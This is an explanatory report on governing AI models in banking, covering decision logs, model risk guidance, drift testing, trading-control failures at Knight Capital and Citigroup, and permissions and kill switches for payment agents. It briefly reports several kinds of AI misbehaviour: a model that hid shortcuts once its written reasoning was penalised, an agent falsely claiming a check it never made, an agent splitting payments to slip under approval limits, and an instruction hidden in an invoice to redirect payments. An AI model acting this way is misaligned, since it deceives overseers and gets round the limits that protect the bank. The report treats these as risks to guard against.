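Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue against an absolute requirement for explainability. They would let firms use a complex model that falls somewhat short of the standards if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In exchange, the firm would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, continuous monitoring, stricter control of data and more human oversight, and be ready to switch the model off quickly. Where banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, supervisors could limit them to certain types of loan or set a minimum for the result. They reason that a ban would deny firms better tools for managing risk and could leave customers worse off.

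The condition about performance is the most important part of this proposal. Suppose a complex model would cut defaults on a bank's 50,000 loans from 6% to 5.9%. If each default loses the bank $7,500, avoiding 50 of them would save $375,000, which is too little to justify no longer being able to see how the bank makes its decisions. A cut to 5% would save $3.75 million, a much stronger reason to use the model. Firms should have to show this comparison, because complex models do not always perform better. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note doubts in a Canadian supervisor's report about whether they necessarily predict better than interpretable ones.

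The safeguards vary in usefulness more than the proposal implies. The electrician's model would have passed a stability test because it returned 14% every time. Human oversight adds little if the reviewer sees only that number. Only control of data would have found the missing account. No supervisor can waive the bank's duty to the applicant, since American lenders must give specific reasons however well their models perform. The argument for substitutes is therefore good for a model that flags suspicious payments for staff to investigate, but weak for one that refuses people loans.

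### Records that let a supervisor reconstruct a decision

An examiner who opens the electrician's file a year later should be able to work out what happened without interviewing anyone. The table shows a minimum record.

| Field | Entry | What an examiner can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Scoring model 4.2; limit 12% | Rerun the same model, not its successor |
| Inputs | Credit file; $2,400 a month from one linked account | Check the figures and look for missing sources |
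| Output | 14%; refusal; text of the notice | Recalculate the reasons and compare them with the notice |
| Tools used | Payment-data feed; notice-drafting tool | Trace a fault into another system |
| Reviewer's action | Refusal confirmed; bank statements not opened | Judge whether the review was real |
| Time | File opened 10:02, closed 10:06 | Compare with the reviewer's workload |

The words "one linked account" could reveal the fault, but rerunning the model on these inputs would not. With that detail, the bank could also search for every self-employed applicant with a single account to find others it may owe an apology.

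The bank has to keep the notice itself as well as the data behind it. Large language models choose each word partly at random, so rerunning the drafting tool with the same request can produce a different notice from the one the electrician received.

Firms should keep records for at least as long as customers have to complain. US lenders must keep application records for 25 months, but only 12 for business credit such as the van loan. The EU AI Act requires firms to keep system logs for at least six months, so an applicant who discovers the mistake in month eight could find that the log has been deleted.

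AI agents need a log of every action, since one task can involve hundreds. For each step, the log should show which tool the agent called, what it sent, what came back and when. Storage costs little, since a million actions a month at five kilobytes each would take up only five gigabytes. Software outside the agent's control should write the log, and neither the agent nor the team that runs it should be able to edit the entries.

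Many models also write out their reasoning as they work. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that this text can resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the model reached its answer, so readers may be tempted to treat it as a first-hand account when it is not reliable evidence. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Afterwards, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

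Suppose an invoice agent writes that it checked a supplier's account number against the bank's register before paying. If the log contains no request to the register, the check did not happen. The agent's written reasoning can't prove that it did something, but an examiner would have believed it if the bank had kept nothing else. A log can't prove why an agent acted, so the reasoning is still worth keeping. It can suggest where to look and may reveal that the agent misunderstood its task.

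### The costs of disclosure

Telling people how a model works helps some of them cheat. An applicant who learns that another $500 a month would have secured the loan could ask a relative to pay that amount into her account and then return it. Paying off a debt, by contrast, makes her a safer borrower. The bank can guard against faked income by asking for invoices when recorded income suddenly rises. It has less reason to publish its exact rule, since that would help cheats the most and was of least use to participants in the experiment by Belton and colleagues. Fraud controls call for more secrecy. A customer whose payment the bank has blocked needs to know how to release it, but only staff and supervisors should see the signals that triggered the block.

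The decision record poses a greater privacy risk than the notice. A file complete enough for an examiner contains months of someone's bank statements, including payments to doctors or charities. The bank should restrict access to these files and delete them once the retention period ends.

Claims of trade secrecy deserve more suspicion. *AI Opacity in the Financial Industry and How to Break It* observes that firms may leave a model unexplained deliberately or because it is technically hard to explain. An outsider cannot easily tell which reason applies. The procedure from the Dun & Bradstreet case deals with this well, because an authority can examine the model in confidence while the customer receives only what she needs. The bank can tell the electrician that it recorded $2,400 a month without revealing anything useful to competitors.

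Disclosures probably fail most often because customers don't read them. Fairer Finance's *Credit market disclosure* (2023) found that people have a limited appetite for information when they apply for financial products, and that overloading them can make them read less. Customers also misunderstand familiar figures. In *Navigating the disclosure trade-off*, an FCA experiment on the cost of credit, participants poorly understood the annual percentage rate, and many assumed that a low rate meant a low total cost.

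The number of people who read a notice can matter more than how well it explains the decision. Suppose 500 refused applicants have a missing account, 30% of them read a short notice and 92% of those readers spot the error. That uncovers 138 mistakes. If 95% of readers spot the error in a fuller notice but only 15% of applicants read it, it uncovers about 71. The Consumer Duty already requires British firms to test their communications where appropriate. The electrician's bank could randomly send each applicant one of two versions and count how many people write back about a second account after receiving each.

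## Testing and monitoring models

Only the bank can test a model on thousands of customer files at once, though customers can spot wrong figures in their own. It does this through model risk management, its process for listing, validating, monitoring and retiring the models it relies on. The process works much better for models that return a number than for systems that write text, because the bank can later compare the number with what happened.

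### The life of a scoring model

A model goes through seven steps, and someone should be able to refuse to let it proceed at each one. Supervisors describe the steps in more detail than the refusals, so the last column of the table shows one workable way to handle refusals at the electrician's bank. A validator is an employee or outside expert who tests a model but did not help build it.

| Step | What the bank checks | Who can refuse |
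|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | Which loans and applicants the model is for | The head of lending, who answers for the results |
| Data checks | Whether the records are accurate, complete and typical of future applicants | The named owner of the data |
| Independent validation | Whether the model works on loans its developers did not use | The validator |
| Approval | Whether the remaining weaknesses are tolerable, and under what limits | The chief risk officer, whom the head of lending cannot overrule |
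| Monitoring | Whether the model still performs as it did | The risk function, which can restrict or suspend it |
| Change control | Whether a new version needs fresh tests | The validator, not the developer |
| Retirement | Whether other systems still depend on the model | The risk function, which can also insist on retirement |

The current American text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, divides validation into three parts. Validators judge whether the model's design makes sense, compare its predictions with outcomes, and monitor it after launch. To allow the comparison with outcomes, developers might build the scoring model on loans from 2021 to 2023 and leave the 2024 loans for the validator to test it on. If the model predicts that 6% of the 2024 borrowers would default and 10% did, the validator should not approve it.

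A bank's past loans can't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. The bank could find out by lending to a few people it would normally refuse. Suppose it approves 200 self-employed applicants whose risk of default the model puts at 14%. If the model is right, about 28 will default and the experiment will cost around $30,000. If their true risk is 8%, about 16 will default and the bank will make $60,000.

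Approval often comes with conditions. The Federal Reserve's text allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if the need is urgent and the bank limits the model's use or monitors it more closely. The electrician's bank might cap loans at $5,000 and set the approval to expire after six months. The expiry date matters most because a busy lending department otherwise has little reason to finish validating a model it already uses.

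### From SR 11-7 to its replacement

The US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out this process in April 2011 in guidance known as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted the guidance in 2017. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge" by independent experts and gave control staff the authority to restrict a model's use.

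Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) describes how banks spent heavily on validation cycles and documentation to comply with the guidance. It also reports feedback that the guidance had become more prescriptive in practice than regulators intended, especially at community banks. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the guidance with a shorter text, SR 26-2. The OCC's bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes it to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling. An OCC news release (2026) also mentioned reducing "unnecessary burden".

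The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A smaller bank may still need it if its models are unusually complex or widely used. Departing from the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism", although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The guidance still includes effective challenge, but it no longer identifies anyone who may reject a model, and it has no step for retiring one.

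SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences", which the new text narrows to "adverse financial consequences". This matters for the electrician because wrongly refusing 500 sound applicants costs her bank only $150,000 in forgone profit, so a bank that follows the definition literally could treat the fault as minor. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, which had covered legal compliance as well as the bank's soundness.

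SR 26-2 leaves out generative and agentic AI because the agencies call such models "novel and rapidly evolving". Conventional AI models, including the electrician's scoring model, remain in scope. One defence of the omission, in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, is that no fixed framework could keep pace with the technology. That would justify leaving out detailed tests, but it is a poor reason to leave out the general principles, since a bank can state a chatbot's purpose, test it before launch and monitor the results however fast the technology changes.

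The agencies promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future". The request was still planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA (2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had meanwhile said that regulators should assess whether their guidance was "fit for the future", as ABA Banking Journal reports.

On 4 November 2026 the OCC filled part of the gap with a framework for its own examiners, which it says is more applicable to generative and agentic systems. The OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order. It advises examiners to rank systems by what could go wrong, and notes that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would not cover that simple agent, because it excludes both agents and software that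 only follows fixed rules.

The OCC's framework covers testing, monitoring and approval at key stages. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the framework creates no new expectations for banks. The framework suggests steps a bank "may" take.

### What the omission means for a bank with a language model

Britain and Canada chose broader definitions. SS1/23, from Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, and Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, are also supervisory expectations rather than statutes.

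| | US: SR 26-2 | UK: SS1/23 | Canada: E-23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | April 2026 | May 2024 | May 2027 |
| Main coverage | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Federally regulated institutions, including insurers |
| Language models | Excluded | Fit the definition, which allows outputs that are not numbers | Fit the definition, which names AI and machine learning |
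| Responsibility | The bank assigns roles | A named senior manager has overall responsibility | The bank assigns roles across the model's life |

A large bank that launched the same customer chatbot in London and New York would have to list and validate it as a model in London but could choose its own method in New York. The bank would still be responsible for the results there, because consumer law and the duty to run a safe bank apply to chatbots too. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) cites a June Reuters report that regulators now ask about AI in routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) describes a set of questions, documents and risk tiers published for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks.

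The omission lets American banks choose their methods but leaves them guessing what an examiner will accept. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes a similar complaint. A cautious bank may test too much, while a careless one may test too little and is harder to correct. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat has asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to issue and escalate criticism of banks.

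The boundary is also awkward where one system feeds another. Suppose a language model reads applicants' bank statements and passes their income to the scoring model. SR 26-2 covers only the scoring model, but it treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of that model's risk, so a validator would have to check the language model's figures to test the scoring model properly. Banks would do well to apply the same seven steps to both models.

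### A drift check and what it misses

After launch, the bank needs to know whether its applicants still resemble the people it tested the model on. Many lenders use the population stability index. The bank sorts scores into bands and compares each band's share of applicants now, *a*, with its share at launch, *e*. The index is the sum over all bands of

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

Suppose 30% of applicants were in the low-risk band at launch, 40% in the middle and 30% in the high-risk band. A year later the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%. The low band contributes −0.10 × ln(0.20/0.30), or about 0.041. The middle band contributes nothing, and the high band adds 0.10 × ln(0.40/0.30), or about 0.029. The total is about 0.07, below the usual alarm level of 0.1.

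That alarm level is a convention. If the bank refuses everyone in the high-risk band, refusals have risen from 3,000 to 4,000 per 10,000 applications without the index triggering the alarm. The bank should set a separate alarm on the refusal rate.

Changes in small groups are even harder to see in an average. Suppose 200 of the quarter's 10,000 applicants are self-employed people with one linked account, and a new fault in the payment feed changes their shares in the three bands from 30/40/30 to 10/20/70 percent. Eighty more of them are now in the band that the bank refuses. The index for this group is about 0.70, far above any usual alarm level, but for all applicants together it is about 0.0003.

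Calculating the index for each group solves that problem unless the groups are too small. With three bands, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.01 for a group of 200 and about 0.1 for a group of 20, so the alarm would go off repeatedly for the smaller group when nothing had changed. For very small groups, the bank would learn more by having someone read the files.

The index also can't detect a fault that was there from the start. If the feed has always missed second accounts, the launch figures contain the same error and the index stays at zero. It would also stay at zero if a recession doubled the default rate at every score without changing the mix of applicants. Only repayment records would reveal the rise in defaults, and they arrive months later.

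### Why generative models are harder to test

Banks can test a chatbot with task-specific test sets that check its replies for facts, since no single wording is correct. If a customer asks what happens when she misses a loan payment, a good reply would state the late fee, warn that the bank may tell credit agencies, and not promise to waive anything. Staff who handle such calls should write the questions, including the badly phrased ones that customers ask. A test set covers only what its writers thought of, and it goes out of date when the bank changes its fees.

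Because replies vary, the bank also has to ask each question many times. If a chatbot answers a question wrongly 2% of the time, five runs have only about a 10% chance of catching the fault, and the bank would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. For a set of 500 questions, that means 75,000 replies, which is too many for people to mark. Another language model can mark them, as long as people check a sample of the replies it passed. Consistent replies can still be wrong, because a model may give the same wrong answer every time.

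When a supplier updates a model, the bank may no longer be using the version it tested. The OCC's framework, as Morrison Foerster summarise it, recognises that banks may have to adapt their checks to "continuously updated models". Where the supplier allows it, a bank can keep using the version it has tested until it has tested the next one, though suppliers eventually withdraw old versions. American regulators are revising their guidance on suppliers, and the Federal Reserve's *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) gives firms longer to comment.

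When an update arrives, the bank should compare the old and new versions of the chatbot question by question. Suppose both answer 475 of the 500 questions correctly, or 95%, but the new version fixes 20 old mistakes and makes 20 new ones. If all 20 new mistakes concern customers who are behind on their payments, the update has made the chatbot worse for the people most likely to be harmed by a wrong answer.

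In adversarial testing, testers try to trick the system to find failures that ordinary questions would not reveal. For example, they might hide an instruction in an invoice that tells an agent to change the supplier's account number. The life insurer in the FSB's guidance learned from such testing that people could manipulate its agents. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it will happen, and a week without one may only mean that the testers did not think of the right attack. The bank has to repeat the tests after each update.

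All of these methods can miss rare failures. If one in 5,000 of a chatbot's replies wrongly tells a customer that a debt is settled, a test of 500 replies would miss the problem about nine times in ten. Yet at 100,000 replies a month, the chatbot would mislead about 20 people each month. The OCC's framework sensibly suggests monitoring both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. Software could hold back any chatbot reply that mentions a settled debt until it has checked the account.

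### The FCA's AI Live Testing

Tests before launch can't fully predict how real customers will behave, so the FCA set up AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to deploy a system. It named the first seven participants in December 2025: Gain Credit, Homeprotect, Monzo, NatWest, Santander, Scottish Widows and Snorkl. Their projects included help with debts, complaints, spending and saving. The FCA planned to start a second group in April 2026.

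Firms in the scheme work with FCA staff and Advai, a company that tests AI systems. They discuss how the firm evaluates its system, who governs it and what the firm will monitor once customers are using it. The FCA therefore sees the firm's test methods and early results while the design can still change, whereas ordinary supervision might examine the system only after complaints. The scheme does not suspend any rules, and the firm remains responsible for what its system does.

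Other firms have benefited somewhat, because Live Testing is part of the AI Lab that informed the FCA's October examples of practice. But those examples do not show whether the scheme prevents harm. To judge that, the FCA would need to report how many customers each test reached, how many errors firms found before and after launch, and which projects they changed or abandoned. Even if no system failed seriously, that would prove little with so few participants. If each of seven systems had a 10% chance of a serious failure, there would still be a 48% chance that none of them failed. The firms also volunteered, and those with the weakest controls were probably the least willing to involve the regulator.

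Working this closely with firms can make the FCA appear to endorse their products. A customer who hears that a bank tested its chatbot "with the FCA" may reasonably believe the regulator has checked the answers. FCA staff who helped shape a test might also find it awkward to punish the firm later. The FCA could reduce both problems by publishing failures as well as successes, barring participants from mentioning the scheme in advertising, and leaving enforcement to staff who took no part in it.

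With those limits, the scheme is worth the risk for systems whose mistakes a firm can put right. Without it, the FCA would have to write guidance about systems it had seen only in presentations, and firms would launch many of them anyway. The tests should not leave customers worse off. A firm testing a debt chatbot could start with 500 customers and have staff read every conversation within a day, which would take about 50 hours at six minutes each. It could also agree beforehand to compensate anyone the chatbot misled.

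## Limiting and stopping systems that trade or move money

A bank can later compensate a customer whom its chatbot misled, but it may never recover money that a trading system or payment agent sent by mistake. Testing makes such mistakes rarer but does not rule them out, so firms also need to limit what these systems can do and be able to stop them. Trading firms have done this the longest, because their algorithms place orders too fast for anyone to approve each one. Many of those algorithms follow fixed rules and involve no AI, but a limit on order size works the same way whatever software produced the order.

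### Controls on trading algorithms

Pre-trade limits are software checks that reject an order before it reaches the exchange, for instance because it is too large or would take the firm's total positions above a set amount. A price collar rejects orders priced too far from the market. If a share trades at $50 and the collar is 5%, the firm's system cannot buy above $52.50 or sell below $47.50. A kill switch is for faults that get past these checks.

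The US securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), adopted the Market Access Rule in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls designed to block duplicate orders, orders with a mistaken price or size, and orders that exceed pre-set credit or capital limits. Each broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

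Unlike the American rule, which lets brokers choose their tools, the EU's RTS 6 specifies them. These technical standards have applied since 2018, and Britain kept them when it left the EU. A trading firm must have price collars, maximum order sizes, a cap on the number of messages it sends to an exchange, and a throttle that disables a strategy after a set number of repeated trades until a designated employee turns it back on. Its kill switch must be able to cancel every unexecuted order immediately, and its monitoring alerts must appear within five seconds. Before the firm can send an order that its limits have blocked, its risk function must check the order and a designated person must authorise it.

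Exchanges can also halt trading. American exchanges pause trading in a share for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted band for 15 seconds. They pause the whole market for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% from the previous day's close. EU law requires exchanges to be able to halt trading after a large price move. These halts protect other investors better than they protect the firm at fault, which can lose large sums on thousands of trades at nearly normal prices.

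### Knight Capital, August 2012

Knight Capital, a broker, accounted for about 10% of trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes how an incomplete software update cost the firm more than $460 million in one morning.

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router, Power Peg, had counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight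 had no written procedure requiring a check.

At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began, the eighth server ran Power Peg without its counter and kept sending orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Over the next 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost roughly $10 million for every minute the fault lasted.

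Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen did not display the limits, sent no alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were building up in an account that held several kinds of trade, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. Knight had given its technology team no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system, and the team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well.

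Knight's price collar did not help because it allowed prices up to 9.5% away from the market and did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these had. The control best suited to the fault would have compared the orders leaving the router with the customer orders coming in, and stopped the router when outgoing orders exceeded incoming ones. The SEC points out that a second technician could also have spotted the missed server.

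A firm-wide limit that blocked orders would have stopped the router even if nobody had foreseen this particular fault. The account where the positions collected had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average rate of about $2.5 million a second, the positions would have passed that limit within the first second. Even a limit of $200 million would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds, and Knight would have lost about $14 million if losses had stayed in proportion to the positions. The firm knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because one of its trading groups already had them for some strategies.

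Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks traded on test data by mistake and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether others could send mistaken orders. Five months later its chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the Market Access Rule, but did not certify that its controls complied. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

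### Citigroup, May 2022

Citigroup's London trading firm had many more controls than Knight. Only about 0.3% of its mistaken order turned into trades, but those trades cost the firm $48 million and coincided with a sharp fall in share prices across Europe.

According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), a trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The trader entered 58 million as the number of units of a share index instead of as their value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that would normally have shown the true value, but its price feed was down that morning and the software had substituted a price of −1. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected.

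| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The team that monitors the firm's own orders hands over to another desk because of planned leave |
| 08:56 | A pop-up lists 711 warnings, 18 of them visible without scrolling. The trader overrides the ones that allow it, then confirms an order for $196 billion |
| 08:56:40 | The trading algorithm starts selling. Within six seconds the covering desk has 284 alerts about oversized orders, and it does not escalate them |
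| By about 09:02 | An index of European shares is down just over 4%. The covering desk calls colleagues and reads the news to find out why |
| 09:07 | The trader sees an unexpected position in another system |
| 09:10:30 | After several attempts, the trader cancels the order. The firm has sold $1.4 billion of shares |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team, whose system had filtered out most of the alerts, emails the covering desk. It gets no reply and follows up four hours later |

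Hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, stopped $248 billion of the order at the start. Controls in the trading algorithm suspended another $163 billion after selling began. The FCA concluded that a hard block on an order's total value, which London lacked, would have prevented the whole incident. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. London's hard block applied to each stock separately and allowed $2 billion for each, so an order for 349 stocks could have reached $698 billion without triggering it. London also had a $100 million limit on an order's total value, but traders could override it. That day's warning did not show an amount because of the missing price feed.

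A $4 billion block is still 69 times the size of the intended trade. If the trader had typed one zero too many, the order would have been for $580 million, and only the warnings could have stopped it. A desk that usually trades in tens of millions could set its hard block at, say, $200 million and send anything larger to a second person for approval. RTS 6 already provides for this kind of exception.

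Of the 711 warnings in the pop-up, 65 were hard blocks, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's (PRA) *Final Notice* (2024). The trader could dismiss the other 646 with one click. People who see warnings like these on harmless orders soon learn to dismiss them, which makes the trader's behaviour easier to understand. The covering desk had a similar problem. It received 284 separate alerts, and a single one reading "$189 billion from one trader" would have been much harder to miss. Staff there spent the critical minutes looking for the cause of the market's fall and did not connect it with their own firm's order.

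Citigroup had also weakened one of its controls. Its trading algorithm suspended sales of a share if the price moved more than a set percentage after the order arrived. The firm raised that threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and did not review it until after the error. At 5%, the algorithm would have suspended more of the orders. Any temporary loosening of a limit should have an expiry date, so that someone has to justify extending the change.

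The PRA found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time, without following an order through all of them. The PRA had also repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls in the four years before the incident. The two authorities fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total, after 30% discounts for settling. Citigroup had gone nine years without the $4 billion block in London but added it 11 days after the error, so neither cost nor difficulty explains the delay.

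### Identity and permissions for AI agents

Knight's router could do a lot of damage, but only by sending orders. An AI agent may look for other ways to reach its goal, using any tool it can access, so a firm has to limit which tools the agent can use as well as how much it can spend.

The FSB's June draft suggests giving each agent its own documented identifier. If five agents share a login, the bank's log cannot show which of them made a payment, and staff cannot suspend one without suspending all five. The draft also applies the principle of least privilege, under which an agent and any sub-agents it starts have only the access their task requires. For example, an agent that pays invoices needs to read the register of suppliers' account numbers, but not to edit it. Permissions can also change with context. The same agent might be able to request a payment only while it is handling an invoice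 that matches an order.

The draft suggests dual authorisation for large payments, which means that two people must approve each one. This adds little if the second approver just trusts the first. Both should see the original invoice and the destination account rather than rely on the agent's summary.

The draft also suggests having a person carry out every payment an agent prepares. This is the safest arrangement, but a bank with thousands of small payments would need a large staff for it. The bank could instead put a separate payment service between the agent and the money, which holds the passwords, compares each request with the limits and refuses any that exceed them. Nobody sees the small payments before they go out, so the limits have to be low enough that the bank can afford to lose the money.

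The FCA's page on agents, published on 24 November 2026, is less specific about controls. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that firms should be able to show how much autonomy their systems have, what risks this creates and what controls would manage those risks, both in real time and under stress. The Citigroup error is a good reason to consider stress when assessing controls, because a single fault weakened two safeguards. The missing price feed disabled the trader's check on the order's value and removed the amount from a warning. A later article, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O’Hanlon, 2026), reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers.

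Firms must also prepare for their customers' agents. Albu reports that the FCA wants firms to work out how they would recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent is allowed to do and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. The FCA also asks firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an agent at all.

Suppose the electrician gives an agent her banking password so that it can buy parts, and it tries to pay $4,000 to a van dealer. Because the password is correct, the bank cannot tell the agent from the electrician. If the agent had its own identity, she could limit it to $200 a day, and the bank could ask her to confirm anything larger on her phone. This would work much better with a common standard for telling banks what an agent may do. Such a standard may be coming. PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*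 (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution.

### One payment agent and its limits

Suppose the electrician's bank uses an agent to pay its own suppliers. On a normal day the agent pays about a dozen invoices, worth $6,000 in total. The bank, as human-in-command, might set these permissions.

| Action | Who decides |
|---|---|
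| Read invoices, match them to orders, prepare payments | The agent alone |
| Pay up to $2,000 to an approved supplier account | The agent alone, up to $20,000 in any 24 hours |
| Pay more than $2,000 and up to $25,000 | One employee |
| Pay more than $25,000 | Two employees |
| Add a supplier or change an account number | An employee, after phoning the supplier on a number already on file |
| Change the agent's limits, permissions or log | Staff outside the team that runs the agent; never the agent |

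The payment service alerts an employee before any payment that would take the agent's own spending above $10,000 in 24 hours, and refuses any payment that would take it above $20,000.

Now suppose a dishonest supplier manipulates the agent into paying false invoices of $2,000, one a minute. The alert goes out when the agent requests the sixth payment, so the bank can lose at most $10,000 before a person is alerted. If the employee takes an hour to respond, the cap stops the payments at $20,000. Without the cap, the agent would send another $120,000 during that hour.

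A slower theft would do more damage. The agent's genuine payments total about $4,000 a day less than the alert level, so a supplier who stole that amount every working day would take $80,000 in four weeks without triggering an alert. The bank therefore also needs an employee to compare payments with deliveries. Weekly checks should limit the loss to about $20,000.

If the cap applied to each calendar day, the agent could pay out $20,000 just before midnight and another $20,000 just after. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period prevents this.

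Splitting a payment gets around the $2,000 limit. An $18,000 invoice would go to an employee for approval, but nine $2,000 invoices would not, and their total would stay within the daily cap. The supplier might split the bill deliberately, or the agent might do it unprompted, for example if it has been told to pay everyone by Friday and finds that large payments wait for approval while small ones go through.

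A cumulative limit for each supplier closes this gap. The payment service approves a payment of *x* automatically only if

*x* + *S* ≤ *L*

where *S* is the total the agent has already sent to that supplier during the past week and *L* is the weekly limit. If *L* is $3,000, the first $2,000 goes through. The second would bring the total to $4,000, so it goes to an employee, who can see that the invoices belong together. The supplier gets $2,000 instead of $18,000.

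For this to work, *S* must include payments still in progress. If it counted only completed payments, the agent could send all nine requests at once, and the service would approve each because *S* was still zero. Knight made this mistake with the position limits of some trading groups, which ignored outstanding orders. The limits must also cover every agent that uses the same bank account, since five agents with separate caps of $20,000 could pay out $100,000 in a day. Citigroup's London desk had the same weakness on a much larger scale, with limits on the separate stocks in an order but no hard limit on their sum.

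### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Cabral (2026) reports in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* that Binance traced the attack to fake job interviews and the use of one of its own AI tools. The company has since rebuilt systems and withdrawn the credentials linked to the affected engineers. A cybersecurity expert in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* says the theft exposed failures in workplace AI security as well as the risk from fake interviews.

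Yi He, Binance's co-chief executive, said the theft may be connected with overly broad access that the company granted while introducing internal AI tools, according to InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026). Investigators had not established the final technical cause when that article appeared in late November, so it is too early to claim that tighter permissions would have prevented the theft. Binance will nonetheless restrict employees to the information their jobs require and bring in three outside security companies to audit the exchange, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026).

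An AI agent that is better at understanding instructions and noticing suspicious requests is harder to manipulate, but good judgement offers little protection once an attacker controls the agent or the account that gives it orders. The possible loss then depends on what the agent can access. An invoice agent that makes a mistake every week but cannot spend more than $20,000 a day is less dangerous to a bank than a nearly perfect one with access to the bank's reserves.

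Like Citigroup's price threshold, the permissions at Binance had become looser for a business reason. Firms that introduce AI tools are under pressure to loosen permissions, because a tool with access to everything is more useful and easier to set up. They should treat a request for wider access like a request for a higher trading limit, with a named approver and an expiry date.

A firm cannot count on others being able or willing to stop money after it has left. InternetUA reports that the issuers of the stolen tokens had frozen about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. More than $600 million passed through THORChain, a service that exchanges cryptocurrencies without identifying its users. It kept processing the thieves' transactions after the FBI had asked operators to block them.

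### Reducing autonomy in steps

A kill switch can work in stages. The bank's payment agent, for example, could have four settings. In the first, its normal setting, it would pay small invoices on its own. In the second, it would still prepare payments, but an employee would approve each one. In the third, it could read invoices and draft payments but not submit them. In the fourth, staff would turn it off, withdraw its credentials and hold any payments still in the queue. Turning off the model alone would not stop payments it had already requested, which is why RTS 6 defines its kill switch by the orders it cancels.

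The FSB's draft suggests that firms define in advance which events move a system from one form of oversight to another. One payment to the wrong supplier might mean that a person has to approve every action the agent takes for a week, while any sign of manipulation should turn it off at once. Software can impose these restrictions automatically, because a mistaken one wastes only some staff time. Someone outside the team that runs the agent should decide whether to restore its autonomy, since that team has the most to gain from getting it working again.

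A new agent can go through the same steps in reverse. The draft advises limiting what agents can reach until the firm is confident in them, and the bank can base that confidence on a measured error rate. If employees check 1,000 payments that the agent has prepared and find no errors, its true error rate is probably below 0.3%. At a dozen invoices a day, that takes about four months. This evidence covers only ordinary mistakes, so the agent might still pay the first invoice written to deceive it.

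### When stopping does harm

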